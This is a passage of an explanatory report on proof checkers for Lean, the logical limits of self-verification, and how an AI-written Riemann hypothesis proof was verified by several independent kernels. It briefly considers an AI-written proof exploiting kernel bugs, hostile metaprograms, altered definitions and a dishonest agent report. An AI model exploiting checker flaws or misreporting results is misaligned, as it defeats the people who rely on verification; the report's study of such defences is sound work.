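The abandoned checker produced a useful way to handle inductive types. When a user declares one, the kernel generates a recursion function for it and rules for computing with that function. A consistency proof must assign a set to every type that a user could declare and show that all the generated rules hold in that set.

Nested types, the kind behind the Collatz episode, are the most awkward to handle. The official kernel builds an equivalent group of simpler types that refer to each other, then copies over the recursion function and its rules. In the simpler group, those rules may hold only as proved equations, not by computation. Breitner therefore wanted to target set theory, which has only one kind of equality. In set theory, a proof that a = b justifies replacing a with b anywhere, so a proved equation can serve as a computation rule.

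Breitner had the program construct these proofs as ordinary Lean theorems, and then extended the method from nested types to all inductive types. The result was lean-inductive-models, whose five basic types are

- equality;
- quotients, which treat related values as the same;
- a type with one element;
- pairs, in which the type of the second part may depend on the first part;
- the natural numbers.

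Lists, for example, can be built from simpler types. One way to represent the list 5, 8 is as its length followed by nested pairs, (2, (5, (8, ∗))), where ∗ is the only element of the one-element type. The type of the nested pairs depends on the length, which determines how many pairs there are. One then has to prove that recursion over these pairs obeys the rules for lists. With such constructions, someone proving a checker consistent only has to interpret five basic types as sets, rather than every type a user might define.

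### con-leche

De Moura describes con-leche as the first kernel for Lean that is both written in Lean and proved consistent. Claude Fable and Opus models wrote the program and the proof, under what de Moura calls heavy supervision by Breitner. Lean has included con-leche since version 4.35.0 in October. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that it was one of the kernels that accepted this AI-written proof in November.

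The soundness theorem for con-leche is that every environment it accepts has a model in set theory. An environment is the kernel's store of definitions and theorems, and it has a model if one can interpret everything in it as sets, as in Carneiro's thesis. False is the empty set in that interpretation, so an accepted environment cannot contain a proof of False. The soundness proof assumes that the set theory is consistent.

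The thesis had proved on paper that the logic of an earlier version of Lean was consistent. Lean 4's kernel added nested types and a rule that makes any structure definitionally equal to the one rebuilt from its fields, so, as Carneiro notes, the old proof no longer applied directly. con-leche's theorem is about the newer language and a program that checks it.

The theorem about con-leche differs in kind from the one planned for lean4lean. Carneiro's specifications connect the code to the typing rules, and a further proof has to connect those rules to sets. The con-leche theorem connects acceptance to sets directly, so it would still hold if con-leche accepted an expression that Lean's rules do not allow, provided the expression was true when interpreted in sets. That doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true, but someone who wants to know whether the official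 kernel follows Lean's rules will learn more from lean4lean.

Con-leche is fast despite any extra checks it has to make, so a proof of consistency doesn't seem to require a slower checker. On an export of all of Mathlib, con-leche executes 0.69 times as many machine instructions as the official kernel, and with eight threads it finishes in about 100 seconds. That time isn't comparable to lean4lean's 58.8 minutes, which Carneiro measured on a single thread and an older Mathlib. The instruction count is a fairer comparison, and it also favours con-leche.

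The proof needs upkeep. Lean's developers are simplifying the kernel's logic, and Arthur Adjedj has already submitted several of the changes. According to de Moura, Breitner is making the same changes to con-leche and repairing its proof each time, so that the simplification doesn't introduce new holes. Changes to an ordinary kernel get no comparable check.

### con-ron

The soundness theorem is about con-leche as a function in Lean's logic, so anyone who runs the compiled program still has to trust Lean's compiler, its runtime and its library for large numbers. Milawa and Candle avoid this problem because their proofs cover the machine code.

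Breitner dealt with it by using AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron. Breitner then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code in Lean, to prove that con-ron refines con-leche's checking algorithm. This matters for soundness because the original algorithm would accept any environment that con-ron accepts, so the consistency theorem applies.

De Moura argues that any remaining soundness bugs are most likely to be in Lean's compiler or runtime, and that the same bug is very unlikely to exist in Rust's. A false proof that exploited a bad memory counter in Lean's runtime might get past con-leche, but con-ron manages memory differently and should reject it. Running both checkers therefore gives users good protection against this kind of fault. It adds no protection against an error in the algorithm or the consistency theorem, because con-ron depends on them too. Users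 also have to trust that Aeneas represents Rust programs correctly.

### Checking the checker's proof

The systems differ in where their proofs live and how much of the running program they cover.

| Checker | Prover that holds the proof | What acceptance implies | How far down the proof goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milawa | HOL4 | the statement is true | machine code |
| Candle | HOL4 | the statement is valid in higher-order logic | machine code |
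| MetaRocq | Rocq | the expression is well typed | function in Rocq and the first stage of compilation |
| lean4lean | Lean | the expression is well typed (proof unfinished) | function in Lean |
| con-leche | Lean | the environment has a model in set theory | function in Lean |
| con-ron | Lean | the same as for con-leche | Rust source code |

con-leche is meant to catch mistakes by the official Lean kernel, yet the official kernel is what checks con-leche's proof. This is circular, but how much harm it does depends on what a flaw in the official kernel could hide.

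If the kernel has a flaw that con-leche's proof doesn't rely on, the proof is still valid, and con-leche will reject false theorems that exploit the flaw. Any flaw in the kernel is probably of this kind, because a proof was unlikely to trigger the soundness flaws of 2026 by accident, and con-leche came out after they were fixed. However, an AI wrote con-leche's proof, and it might have triggered a flaw that a human author would never encounter.

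The official kernel would accept a false soundness theorem for con-leche only if con-leche contained a bug and its proof exploited a flaw in the kernel at a point where valid reasoning would have failed. Users would then have more confidence in con-leche than is justified.

Even then, the flaw would only hide the bug. con-leche runs the same code whether or not its soundness theorem is true, so a flaw in the official kernel cannot make it accept anything new. Anyone trying to get a false theorem past con-leche would still have to find its bug. At worst, con-leche is an unverified second kernel, much like nanoda. The practical danger is that people might stop running other kernels because they believe this one has been proved correct.

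Other kernels can test whether con-leche's proof depends on a flaw in the official kernel, because a checker without that flaw will reject such a proof. con-leche's proof is an ordinary Lean proof, so anyone can export it and run an independently written checker on it. The public tests at the Lean Kernel Arena include one named con-leche, presumably such an export, which every checker is expected to accept. kiota, the Rust kernel written from scratch, accepts it in 2.65 minutes.

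Such a result is better evidence than acceptance by lean4lean, which derives from the official kernel's code. con-leche can also check its own proof, but this is weak evidence, since a bug in con-leche might make it accept a faulty step in that proof. Rechecking the proof after each repair to the official kernel also helps.

None of this would reveal a contradiction in Lean's logic, which all these kernels share. Milawa and Candle are in a better position because their correctness proofs rely on HOL4's logic, which is much simpler than Lean's and, in Milawa's case, different from the logic being checked. For con-leche, the corresponding step would be to repeat the proof in a prover based on set theory. The new proof would depend on that prover's kernel, but a single mistake would be unlikely to affect both proofs.

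People also have to read the soundness theorem. Even if every kernel accepted its proof, that would not show that "accepts" refers to the function the program runs, or that "model" means what it does in Carneiro's thesis. The definitions con-leche's theorem relies on are much shorter than its proof, so a person can realistically check them.

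## Can a logic vouch for itself?

A verified checker for SAT certificates needs no assumption beyond the logic used to prove it sound. The soundness theorems for Candle and con-leche need an additional assumption about set theory, which more careful proof work would not remove. Theorems by Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb imply that a consistent logic with enough arithmetic cannot prove that a checker for all of its own proofs is sound.

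### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

Formal proofs are finite texts, so people can encode each one as a whole number. "p is provable in the logic L" then becomes the claim that some whole number encodes a proof of p in L. Logicians write this claim as □p, and any L that includes basic arithmetic can express it. The claim that L is consistent is "not □False".

If L is consistent, L does not prove that L is consistent (Gödel's second incompleteness theorem). Gödel only outlined the argument in 1931, and David Hilbert and Paul Bernays later gave a full proof. Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, describe a Lean proof that covers every consistent theory that includes a certain weak form of arithmetic and whose axioms a machine can recognise. They mostly reasoned about the structures in which the axioms hold, because writing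 out all the formal derivations would have meant working with a formal system inside a formal system inside Lean.

Löb's theorem, from 1955, is more general: if L proves "if p is provable in L, then p", then L also proves p. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) illustrates it with the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved at the time. If a logic could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable in this logic, then it is true", the logic would also prove the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis were false.

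The proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts about provability:

- **Fact 1.** If L proves p, then L proves □p, because L can carry out the check of a given proof.
- **Fact 2.** L proves that if □(p → q) and □p, then □q.
- **Fact 3.** L proves that if □p, then □□p. This is Fact 1 again, now proved inside L.

It also uses Gödel's method for building sentences that refer to themselves. This gives a sentence S that L proves equivalent to "if S is provable, then p", or □S → p. Now suppose that L proves □p → p. The standard argument, as in Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem*, then runs:

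1. L proves S → (□S → p), by the construction of S.
2. L proves □S → (□□S → □p), by Facts 1 and 2.
3. L proves □S → □□S, by Fact 3, and therefore □S → □p.
4. L proves □S → p, by combining step 3 with the supposition □p → p.
5. L proves S, because S is equivalent to what step 4 proved.
6. L proves □S, by Fact 1, and therefore p, by step 4.

### The missing soundness theorem

Suppose someone writes a checker in L for all of L's own proofs. Under the usual soundness theorem, if the checker accepts a proof of any sentence s, then denote s holds. Alfred Tarski showed that a consistent logic of this kind cannot define truth for its whole language, so nobody can define the function denote in L or state the full theorem there.

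L can still state its own soundness one sentence at a time, as □p → p (if L proves p, then p is true). By Löb's theorem, L can prove this only for sentences it can already prove. *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, a 2022 paper on heuristic arguments, concludes from this that a proof system can establish its own reliability on a question only when it can already settle that question.

The case where p is False is the most damaging. "If False is provable, then False" means that L is consistent. If L proved this, it would also prove False, by Löb's theorem. So a consistent logic cannot prove even that its own checker never accepts a proof of False, which is Gödel's second theorem.

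Harrison describes an apparent way out, based on a 1936 definition by J. Barkley Rosser. All possible proofs go in a numbered list, and a modified checker accepts a proof of p only if nothing up to that point in the list proves "not p". The list contains a proof of "not False", so the modified checker rejects every supposed proof of False after it, and a finite computation can check the earlier ones. If L is consistent, it can therefore prove that the modified checker never accepts a proof of False. The modified checker would then accept the same proofs as the ordinary one, but L cannot prove that the two agree. This is one more reason to read the definitions behind a consistency theorem such as con-leche's.

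L can also come close to proving its own consistency. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) shows that L can prove "for every number g, L proves that g is not a proof of 0 = 1". Either g is not such a proof, and a finite computation confirms this, or it is, and L is inconsistent and proves everything. But L cannot drop the inner "L proves" and conclude that no g is a proof of 0 = 1.

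Something similar happens with ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC proves that for every finite set of its axioms, there is a ZFC proof that those axioms are consistent. This does not amount to a proof that ZFC itself is consistent, even though any single proof uses only finitely many axioms, because ZFC has again shown only that these consistency statements have proofs, not that they are all true. Harrison notes that a soundness principle becomes provable if it covers only proofs from one fixed, finite set of the axioms. Lean allows a comparable restriction. Its types come in an infinite series of universes, and the higher ones are large enough to model the part of Lean that uses only the lower ones. In principle, Lean can therefore prove the soundness of a checker that accepts only proofs using universes below a fixed level.

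### Languages that are too weak for the problem

Propositional formulas cannot refer to numbers, so they cannot express claims about their own proofs, and nobody can build the sentence S from them. Their truth is also easy to define, because a short recursive function computes the value of any formula once each variable is set to true or false. The host logic can define this function and prove that every step of a certificate respects it, so the soundness theorem needs no extra assumption.

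Much richer languages escape as well. *HOL in HOL* (Benzmüller and Kirchner, 2026) uses Isabelle to study higher-order logic, the logic of the HOL family of provers. This logic can make claims about functions and about functions of functions. The paper first leaves out the axiom of infinity, which guarantees infinitely many objects. The remaining logic has a model with one object and two truth values. Every type in this model is finite. For example, there are two functions from objects to truth values and four from truth values to truth values. Every provable sentence is true in this model and False is not, so the logic is consistent. Isabelle proves all this with no added assumption.

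Under the axiom of infinity, some function from objects to objects never gives two objects the same result and misses at least one object. "Add one" on the natural numbers is such a function. No finite model satisfies this axiom, because a function from a finite set to itself that never repeats a result must reach every element.

An infinite model has to include the natural numbers, all sets of natural numbers, all sets of those sets, and so on. In Isabelle, the function that gives each sentence its meaning needs a single type that holds all these levels. But every type in higher-order logic is only finitely many steps above the natural numbers, so Isabelle cannot prove that any of its types is large enough. Other methods would fail too, at least once the axiom of choice is included, because the logic would then be strong enough to imitate the core of Isabelle's own logic, and Gödel's theorem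 would apply.

The difficulty starts with a single sentence that has no finite model. Requiring infinitely many objects through an endless list of axioms does not cause it. Isabelle can also prove the consistency of a list saying that there is at least one object, at least two, at least three, and so on. Any proof of False would use only finitely many of these axioms, and a large enough finite model satisfies those.

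Benzmüller and Kirchner get around this obstacle by assuming that a sufficiently large universe of sets exists. Harrison did the same for HOL Light in 2006 by adding one axiom about a large type. These proofs are useful for finding mistakes in a logic's rules, but they will not persuade anyone who doubts the logic, because their assumption is stronger than the logic it is meant to support.

### Inner and outer HOL

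Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar turned such a soundness theorem into a tool for drawing conclusions in HOL4. They distinguish outer HOL, the higher-order logic in which HOL4's users prove theorems, from inner HOL, the same logic described as data, with terms as trees and proofs built by formal rules. For a given formula φ, their tool proves in outer HOL that if φ's copy is provable in inner HOL, then φ is true. This theorem needs an assumption about a large type.

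The argument builds on earlier work by Kumar and colleagues, which showed that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model of inner HOL, where a model interprets terms as sets. Fallenstein and Kumar added a model that mirrors outer HOL. A function called `to_inner` maps each outer value, such as a number or the function "add one", to a distinct set in the model. Their program then proves that the meaning of φ's copy matches φ, starting with the smallest parts of the formula and working upwards. For example, once it has matched the copies of f and x with the originals, it uses a general lemma to match the copy of f applied to x.

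The program has to produce a new theorem for each formula, because Tarski's result rules out a single definition of truth for all of them. The program also works when φ is false, and the theorem then amounts to a proof that inner HOL cannot prove φ.

All the sets in the model belong to one type, μ, which must be large enough to hold copies of the other types. This type cannot hold a copy of itself, so φ must not mention μ. Fallenstein and Kumar assume that the size of μ is a strongly inaccessible cardinal. This means that μ is uncountable, that the set of all subsets of any smaller set is still smaller than μ, and that the union of any smaller collection of smaller sets is too. Fallenstein and Kumar note that the construction needs less than this, but set theorists have long studied the assumption.

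The two copies are unequal because outer HOL may assume that an inaccessible cardinal exists, while proofs in inner HOL may use only the ordinary axioms. For inner HOL to use the same assumption, outer HOL has to assume a second, larger inaccessible cardinal.

### Trusting a successor

This inequality is a problem for a system that replaces itself, which was the application Fallenstein and Kumar had in mind. Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can install new versions of itself. It could require a proof that the new version is safe, and require that the new version leave the installation procedure, including its proof checker, unchanged. A more flexible system would let the new version change the procedure too.

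The first version must then be able to go from "someone has proved that a new version is safe" to "the new version is safe". If both versions reason in the same logic, this is □p → p for every p of a certain form, which Löb's theorem forbids. A designer could give each version a weaker logic than the one before, but the chain would eventually have to stop. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the problem the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

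Model polymorphism avoids the loss by making the strength of the assumption a variable. Let U(t) mean that there are at least t inaccessible cardinals. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any versions that follow from it, behave safely through t updates. The system installs v only if it receives a proof that for every t, U(t) implies Safe(t, v).

The first version, v₀, can be shown to meet the same condition, by induction on t:

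- For t = 0, ordinary verification of v₀'s own behaviour is enough.
- For t + 1, suppose that U(t + 1) holds and that v₀ installs some version v. The largest cardinal in the chain gives a model of inner HOL in which U(t) is true.
- The proof that came with v shows that U(t) implies Safe(t, v), so Safe(t, v) is true in that model and therefore true outside it.
- Version v is thus safe for the t updates that remain, so v₀ is safe for t + 1.

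Each update uses up one inaccessible cardinal but also leaves one fewer update to come, so the two changes cancel out. A successor can keep the same installation rule and justify it by the same argument. The construction still assumes that U(t) holds for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that this is true in a model of set theory with a Mahlo cardinal, which is a much stronger assumption than a single inaccessible cardinal. They built the reasoning tool but left building a working self-replacing system to future work.

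Others have tried weakening the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) starts from the standard logics of knowledge and belief, many of which assume that whatever an agent knows is true (□p → p for every p). If the agent's language also allows sentences that refer to themselves, Löb's theorem implies that the agent knows everything, including falsehoods. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid this.

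Limiting the length of proofs only partly solves the problem. A consistent logic can prove, by enumerating every proof shorter than a million symbols, that none of them proves False. But Critch showed that, under suitable conditions, a version of Löb's theorem still holds when the limit is a variable that can grow.

### Towers of theories

L cannot prove its own consistency, but one can add that consistency as a new axiom, then add the consistency of the resulting theory, and so on. Alan Turing studied such sequences of theories in 1939. Harrison describes how Turing started from ordinary arithmetic, continued past every finite stage, and showed that the theories together prove every true statement of the form "all numbers pass this mechanical test". Solomon Feferman later used a stronger principle at each stage and showed that the resulting theories together prove every true statement of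 arithmetic.

This does not work as a general method for settling questions about numbers. The infinite stages of the tower need names, and some names look correct but don't describe a genuine stage. Working out which names to trust can be as hard as answering the original question.

Adding a consistency axiom isn't always safe, either. If L is consistent, it remains consistent when we add the false axiom "L is inconsistent", because L cannot disprove that axiom. But if we then add the true statement that this new theory is consistent, we get a contradiction, because the statement implies that L is consistent. Feferman's results rule out this kind of contradiction if the starting theory never proves that a number with some checkable property exists when none does. This is a further assumption, which the starting theory cannot prove about itself.

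Each stage of a tower supports the one below it and needs support from the one above. Kang and Kim therefore describe the benefit of a formal proof as an exchange of assumptions in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026). When proofs are all written in one logic, people rely each time on the consistency of that logic, which many people have examined, instead of on a new untested claim for every program.

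### What Lean's logic assumes

Carneiro's 2019 thesis showed that Lean's logic is consistent if, for every n, ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals is consistent. The inaccessible cardinals provide sets large enough to represent Lean's universes, so a proof that uses few universes needs few inaccessible cardinals.

Lean's logic remains strong without the axiom of choice, although logicians had expected its strength to fall well below that of ordinary set theory. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (Carneiro, 2026) shows that even with only the lowest few universes and the principle that every statement is either true or false, Lean proves the consistency of ZF, which is ZFC without choice. It follows from Gödel's theorem that ZF, if consistent, cannot prove the consistency of even this small part of Lean.

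Consistency alone doesn't guarantee that a logic's theorems are true. If ZFC is consistent, so is ZFC with the added axiom "ZFC is inconsistent", but the extended theory proves at least one false statement about numbers. Kang and Kim explain that consistency is enough when a statement says that every number passes some mechanical test. If such a statement is false, some number fails the test, and the logic can prove that it fails. A logic that also proved the statement would be inconsistent. Fermat's Last Theorem has this form, and so does the claim that a program never reaches a forbidden state.

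The twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, and no single calculation could refute it. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) imagine a mathematician who accepts ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals and receives a Lean proof of the conjecture. Knowing only that Lean is consistent, the mathematician could not conclude that the conjecture is true.

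Bresolin and Mamino close this gap by showing that Lean's logic and this version of set theory prove exactly the same sentences of second-order arithmetic, the language of whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Because a set of whole numbers can encode a real number or a continuous function, this language can also express statements about those, but not about all functions on the real numbers at once.

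One direction of the proof uses Carneiro's interpretation of Lean in set theory. The other uses Benjamin Werner's interpretation of set theory in Lean, where sets are trees. Bresolin and Mamino had to show that the trees that represent numbers behave like Lean's natural numbers, and they checked this part in Lean. This step is necessary because Lean can build models of set theory whose "numbers" include extra elements and in which some false statements about numbers hold.

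The theorem holds only if "infinitely many" means a list of axioms: there is at least one inaccessible cardinal, there are at least two, and so on. Any one proof uses only finitely many of them. The single axiom "there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals" is slightly stronger. With it, set theory could prove that Lean's logic is consistent, which is a statement about numbers that Lean cannot prove unless its logic is inconsistent.

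The result means that anyone who accepts what set theory with inaccessible cardinals proves about ordinary statements about numbers can also accept what Lean's logic proves about them, so for most users Lean's unfamiliar logic adds no new risk there. However, Bresolin and Mamino's theorem covers the logic as Carneiro defined it on paper, not the kernel's code.

### Doubts about axioms and doubts about code

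Kang and Kim stress that a sound theory does not guarantee a sound checker, or vice versa. Lean's failures, including the flaws of summer 2026, have been in its code, not its axioms.

Carneiro reports that nobody found a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel, and that bugs appeared with Lean 4, when developers added kernel features such as nested types and fast arithmetic on large numbers.

Some logics have also turned out to be inconsistent, though usually before many people relied on them. Per Martin-Löf's first type theory, from 1971, had a type of all types, and Jean-Yves Girard soon showed that this leads to a contradiction. Nobody has found a contradiction in ZFC in about a century of use. The AI searches of 2026 add only modest evidence that Lean's logic is consistent, because people mostly directed them at the kernel's code.

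Errors in code are therefore the more pressing worry for someone deciding whether to accept an AI-written proof. Axioms rarely change, while any new release of a kernel can introduce a mistake. Gödel's theorem only rules out using a logic to guarantee all of its own proofs in advance. It doesn't make mistakes in the code harder to find or prevent anyone from checking a particular proof.

Bresolin and Mamino suggest a check that would help with both kinds of doubt. Their proof implies that a program could translate Lean proofs about numbers into proofs in Isabelle/ZF, a version of Isabelle based on set theory. A different kernel would then check each translated proof, and any inaccessible cardinals the proof needed would appear as explicit assumptions. They expect this to take considerable work, and they don't know whether it would be practical for complex proofs.

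## How was an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis checked?

The Riemann hypothesis, formulated in 1859, is about the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model Claude. It had about 17 million lines of code in 175,187 Lean files, or modules. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers counted around 819,000 theorems and lemmas in it and no comments.

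No paper came with the code. Alpöge first said that a prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but later called that figure a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as about 60,000 pages. Alpöge said he had not mastered large parts of the argument. Some people were suspicious of the timing because Anthropic's shares had begun trading the day before, but an author's motives don't affect whether a kernel accepts a proof.

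The Riemann hypothesis is proved. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof on 21 November, about a day after the release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

### Four questions and a ladder of checks

The certification follows four questions that Kevin Buzzard had published on the Xena blog eight days before the release. He meant them for anyone who hears that a proof "is checked in Lean", especially if an AI wrote it:

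1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Buzzard was responding to OpenAI's October release of 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which came with Lean code. For many of them, nobody had yet run all the tests, although he had no reason to expect failures.

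Lean's guide to validating proofs describes a ladder of checks, in which each step also catches what the steps before it catch.

| Check | What it adds | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Blue double check marks in the editor | catches an unfinished proof of the theorem itself and accidental bugs in tactics | a gap in an earlier result that the theorem uses |
| List of axioms | catches gaps and extra axioms anywhere beneath the theorem | code that stores a theorem without showing it to the kernel |
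| Replay of the compiled files through the kernel | catches theorems that bypassed the kernel | forged files, or code that changes what the statement means |
| Comparator with external checkers | catches hostile code, and bugs that only some of the checkers have | a bug that all the checkers share, or a wrong statement to compare with |

The check marks are enough for everyday work. The guide recommends comparator for high-risk cases, including competitions with large rewards and "unaligned AI". Since it classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, Alpöge's proof needed every level of checking in the guide.

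### A statement that depends only on Mathlib

Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, so neither Alpöge nor Claude had to write one. Under that definition, the hypothesis is that if ζ(s) = 0 for a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeta function is zero at every negative even number, and mathematicians call these zeros trivial.

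The condition on 1 is there because Mathlib has to assign the zeta function a value at 1. The zeta function is undefined at that point, but every function in Lean has a value everywhere. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* recounts that the first formal version lacked this condition until Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. The value Mathlib assigns is about −0.977, so the condition makes no difference. If the value had been 0, the statement without the condition would have been false.

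After the release, members of the Lean community put the statement in a separate file, called the challenge file, which imports only Mathlib and has `sorry` where the proof would go. This separation is important because any of the 175,187 modules could contain new notation or a second definition with a familiar name, and a theorem that looks like the Riemann hypothesis could then mean something else. The challenge file doesn't import those modules, so they can't change what its statement means. Sutherland also checked the 8,322 Mathlib files and 378 files from other libraries that the proof used, and found them byte-for-byte identical to the official copies.

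Alpöge's code proves four more theorems. One restates the hypothesis, and three extend it to Dirichlet L-functions, which are used to study primes in arithmetic progressions as the zeta function is used to study all primes. Those three statements came with the release, so fewer people have examined them than have examined Mathlib's definition. They are also narrower than some versions of the "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis", a name that sometimes refers to broader families of functions.

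### Compiling the code and listing the axioms

Andrew Sutherland, at MIT, had compiled every module without error by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. Successful compilation shows that the published code is complete and that Lean can turn each proof script into a proof term. But compiling also runs any metaprograms the author included, so hostile code could tamper with the machine. Maier reports that a second build, in a sandbox cut off from the network, produced an identical exported proof. By the following afternoon, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities. A fault or intrusion on one machine is therefore very unlikely to have affected the result.

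Sutherland then had Lean list the axioms behind the five theorems, and it listed only the three standard ones. This rules out a `sorry` anywhere in the results they depend on, as well as any axiom the author had added. It also rules out `native_decide`, which would have left an axiom for each computation. So, unlike users of Szeider's imported SAT certificates, readers don't have to trust compiled evaluation to accept the proof.

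The list is reliable only if the project's code has not interfered with Lean's records. A tool called `leanchecker` therefore sent the contents of all 175,187 compiled modules through the official kernel again, finishing at about 18:17 with no rejections. The kernel has thus checked every theorem, including any that a metaprogram had recorded without a check. The replay was especially important because, according to Maier, some of the code uses tactics that skip Lean's usual checks before the kernel, so the kernel was the only safeguard.

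### Exporting the proof as data

A replay still reads Lean's compiled files, which someone could forge, so Sutherland exported the proof to a text file. The file lists every definition, statement and proof term that the five theorems depend on, and it contains no tactics or other code to run.

The file is 61.6 GB, about ten times the size of the export of all of Mathlib, and compresses to 7.7 GB. Sutherland published it with a SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint that in practice changes if anyone alters the file. People who download the file can skip the compilation and run a checker of their choice.

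### Matching the theorem to the statement

A kernel that accepts the export confirms that its theorems have proofs, but not that the theorem called `riemannHypothesis` is the one in the challenge file. A dishonest author could make the theorem trivial by keeping Mathlib's name and changing a definition that the theorem depends on.

Comparator looks for such changes. Ideally, its user has the challenge file before the solution arrives. Here the community wrote the file afterward, which a contributor to the Zulip Chat Archive still considered worthwhile because it gives readers a short statement to inspect.

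By the evening of 20 November, comparator had matched the statements and axioms in one run, but its kernels had not finished. Con-leche, a new checker, matches statements with its own program, written independently of comparator. It accepted 51,692 declarations from the challenge and reported that the solution justified all five theorems. An altered definition would get through only if both programs missed the same change.

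### What the kernels reported

The remaining question was whether the proof was valid, or whether it depended on a kernel bug of the kind that people had found that summer. Sutherland's results at 22:05 UTC on the first day were:

| Checker | What it read | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel, through `leanchecker` | compiled modules | accepted | done by about 18:17 |
| nanoda | export | accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
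| con-leche, latest version | export | accepted | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | compiled modules | accepted | done by about 21:55 |
| con-leche and con-ron, as included in Lean 4.36.0 | export | declined | – |
| Official kernel, default and "paranoid" versions | export | still running | – |

nanoda's acceptance rules out an exploit that works only on the official kernel. con-leche's soundness theorem means that neither an error in its own algorithm nor a contradiction in Lean's logic could have produced the result, unless the theorem's proof is faulty or the set theory it assumes is inconsistent.

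lean4lean accepted 175,182 modules with its default settings. On the other five it reached its limit on the number of steps, because those modules have the kernel evaluate a long computation in place of a written proof. When Sutherland raised the limit, it accepted them too.

The older copies of con-leche and con-ron declined the export because they do not support one of its data types, a reflexive inductive type. In such a type, a value can contain a function that returns other values of the same type. An example is a tree whose nodes each have one branch for every natural number, stored as a function from numbers to trees. The latest version of con-leche supports the type.

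A checker rejects a proof when it finds a step it cannot justify, which is a reason to suspect the proof. It declines when the proof contains something it was not built to handle, which is no evidence either way. Declining is safe because the soundness theorem guarantees only that whatever con-leche accepts has a model. If developers hurriedly extended an ordinary checker to accept a famous proof, people would have reason to worry about the new code. With con-leche, they can check whether the soundness theorem has been proved again for the extended version.

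### The unfinished runs and a shorter proof

The communities' statement of 21 November lists the official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the export. But according to Maier, neither that kernel's runs on the full export nor comparator's kernel stages had produced a result by the morning of 22 November. The statement may refer to somebody else's run or to the replay of the compiled modules. Buzzard had said he was waiting for comparator. The official kernel had accepted the compiled modules and other kernels had accepted the export, so the evidence was already very strong, but the last step of Lean's ladder was incomplete for the original proof.

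On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, published a shorter proof of the same five theorems, which made the full procedure much easier. The rewritten proof has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports running comparator on it with six kernels: the official one in its default and paranoid versions, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. All six accepted it, and the run took five hours. Rubinstein's computing cluster did not allow the sandbox, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs gave the same result.

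The two proofs use different versions of Mathlib. The definition of the hypothesis reads the same in both, but Artificial Wasteland notes that some lower-level definitions differ and that Sutherland had not formally checked that the versions are equivalent. The second result therefore confirms the hypothesis only as the newer Mathlib defines it. A mistake in the original proof would affect that result only if the rewriting had carried it over and six kernels had accepted it.

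### Which steps rested on people

People had to judge whether Mathlib's definition expresses the Riemann hypothesis, because a kernel can't check that. The communities say that experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the definition. People also had to put the right statement in the challenge file, choose the checkers and decide which results were enough to accept the proof.

Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and so did Rubinstein in a separate check of the original proof. Claude models also helped to find the proof and wrote con-leche, one of its checkers. Others can repeat the checks without Claude, because Sutherland published the export, its hash and the logs, and Rubinstein published scripts. The checker nanoda also existed before this proof and has a different origin from con-leche. Claude's involvement would have been a serious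 weakness if everyone had relied on one report from one agent, but a dishonest report would soon have conflicted with what other people found on their own machines.

### Checking proofs of this size

Sutherland estimates that running comparator on the original export takes roughly 100 GB of memory and 70 GB of disk space. Running con-leche alone takes about 50 GB of memory. Either amount is more memory than most laptops have, but much less than the 500 GB machine that Anthropic lent Buzzard to compile its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Starting from an export lets many people check a proof that they don't have the equipment to compile.

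Using more processors helps only if the checker can divide its work. The official kernel runs on a single thread, which is why it was still running long after the others had finished. The Lean Kernel Arena lists similar times for nanoda and con-leche on Mathlib, 16 and 17 minutes, but con-leche was more than eight times faster than nanoda on the Riemann proof despite using fewer threads. The difference probably comes more from how well each program spreads its work over threads than from how fast it performs each step.

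The export contains about 3.6 kilobytes for every line of Alpöge's code. At that rate, one of the billion-line libraries that Lean users have proposed would produce a 3.6-terabyte export, and checking it the same way might take several terabytes of memory. For a growing library, de Moura's proposal to recheck only what has changed would help more than a compact export format, because a contributor who adds a thousand lines would not have to wait for a checker to recheck the other billion. But users would then need a trustworthy record of what the checker had already accepted, and a way to confirm that nobody had altered it.

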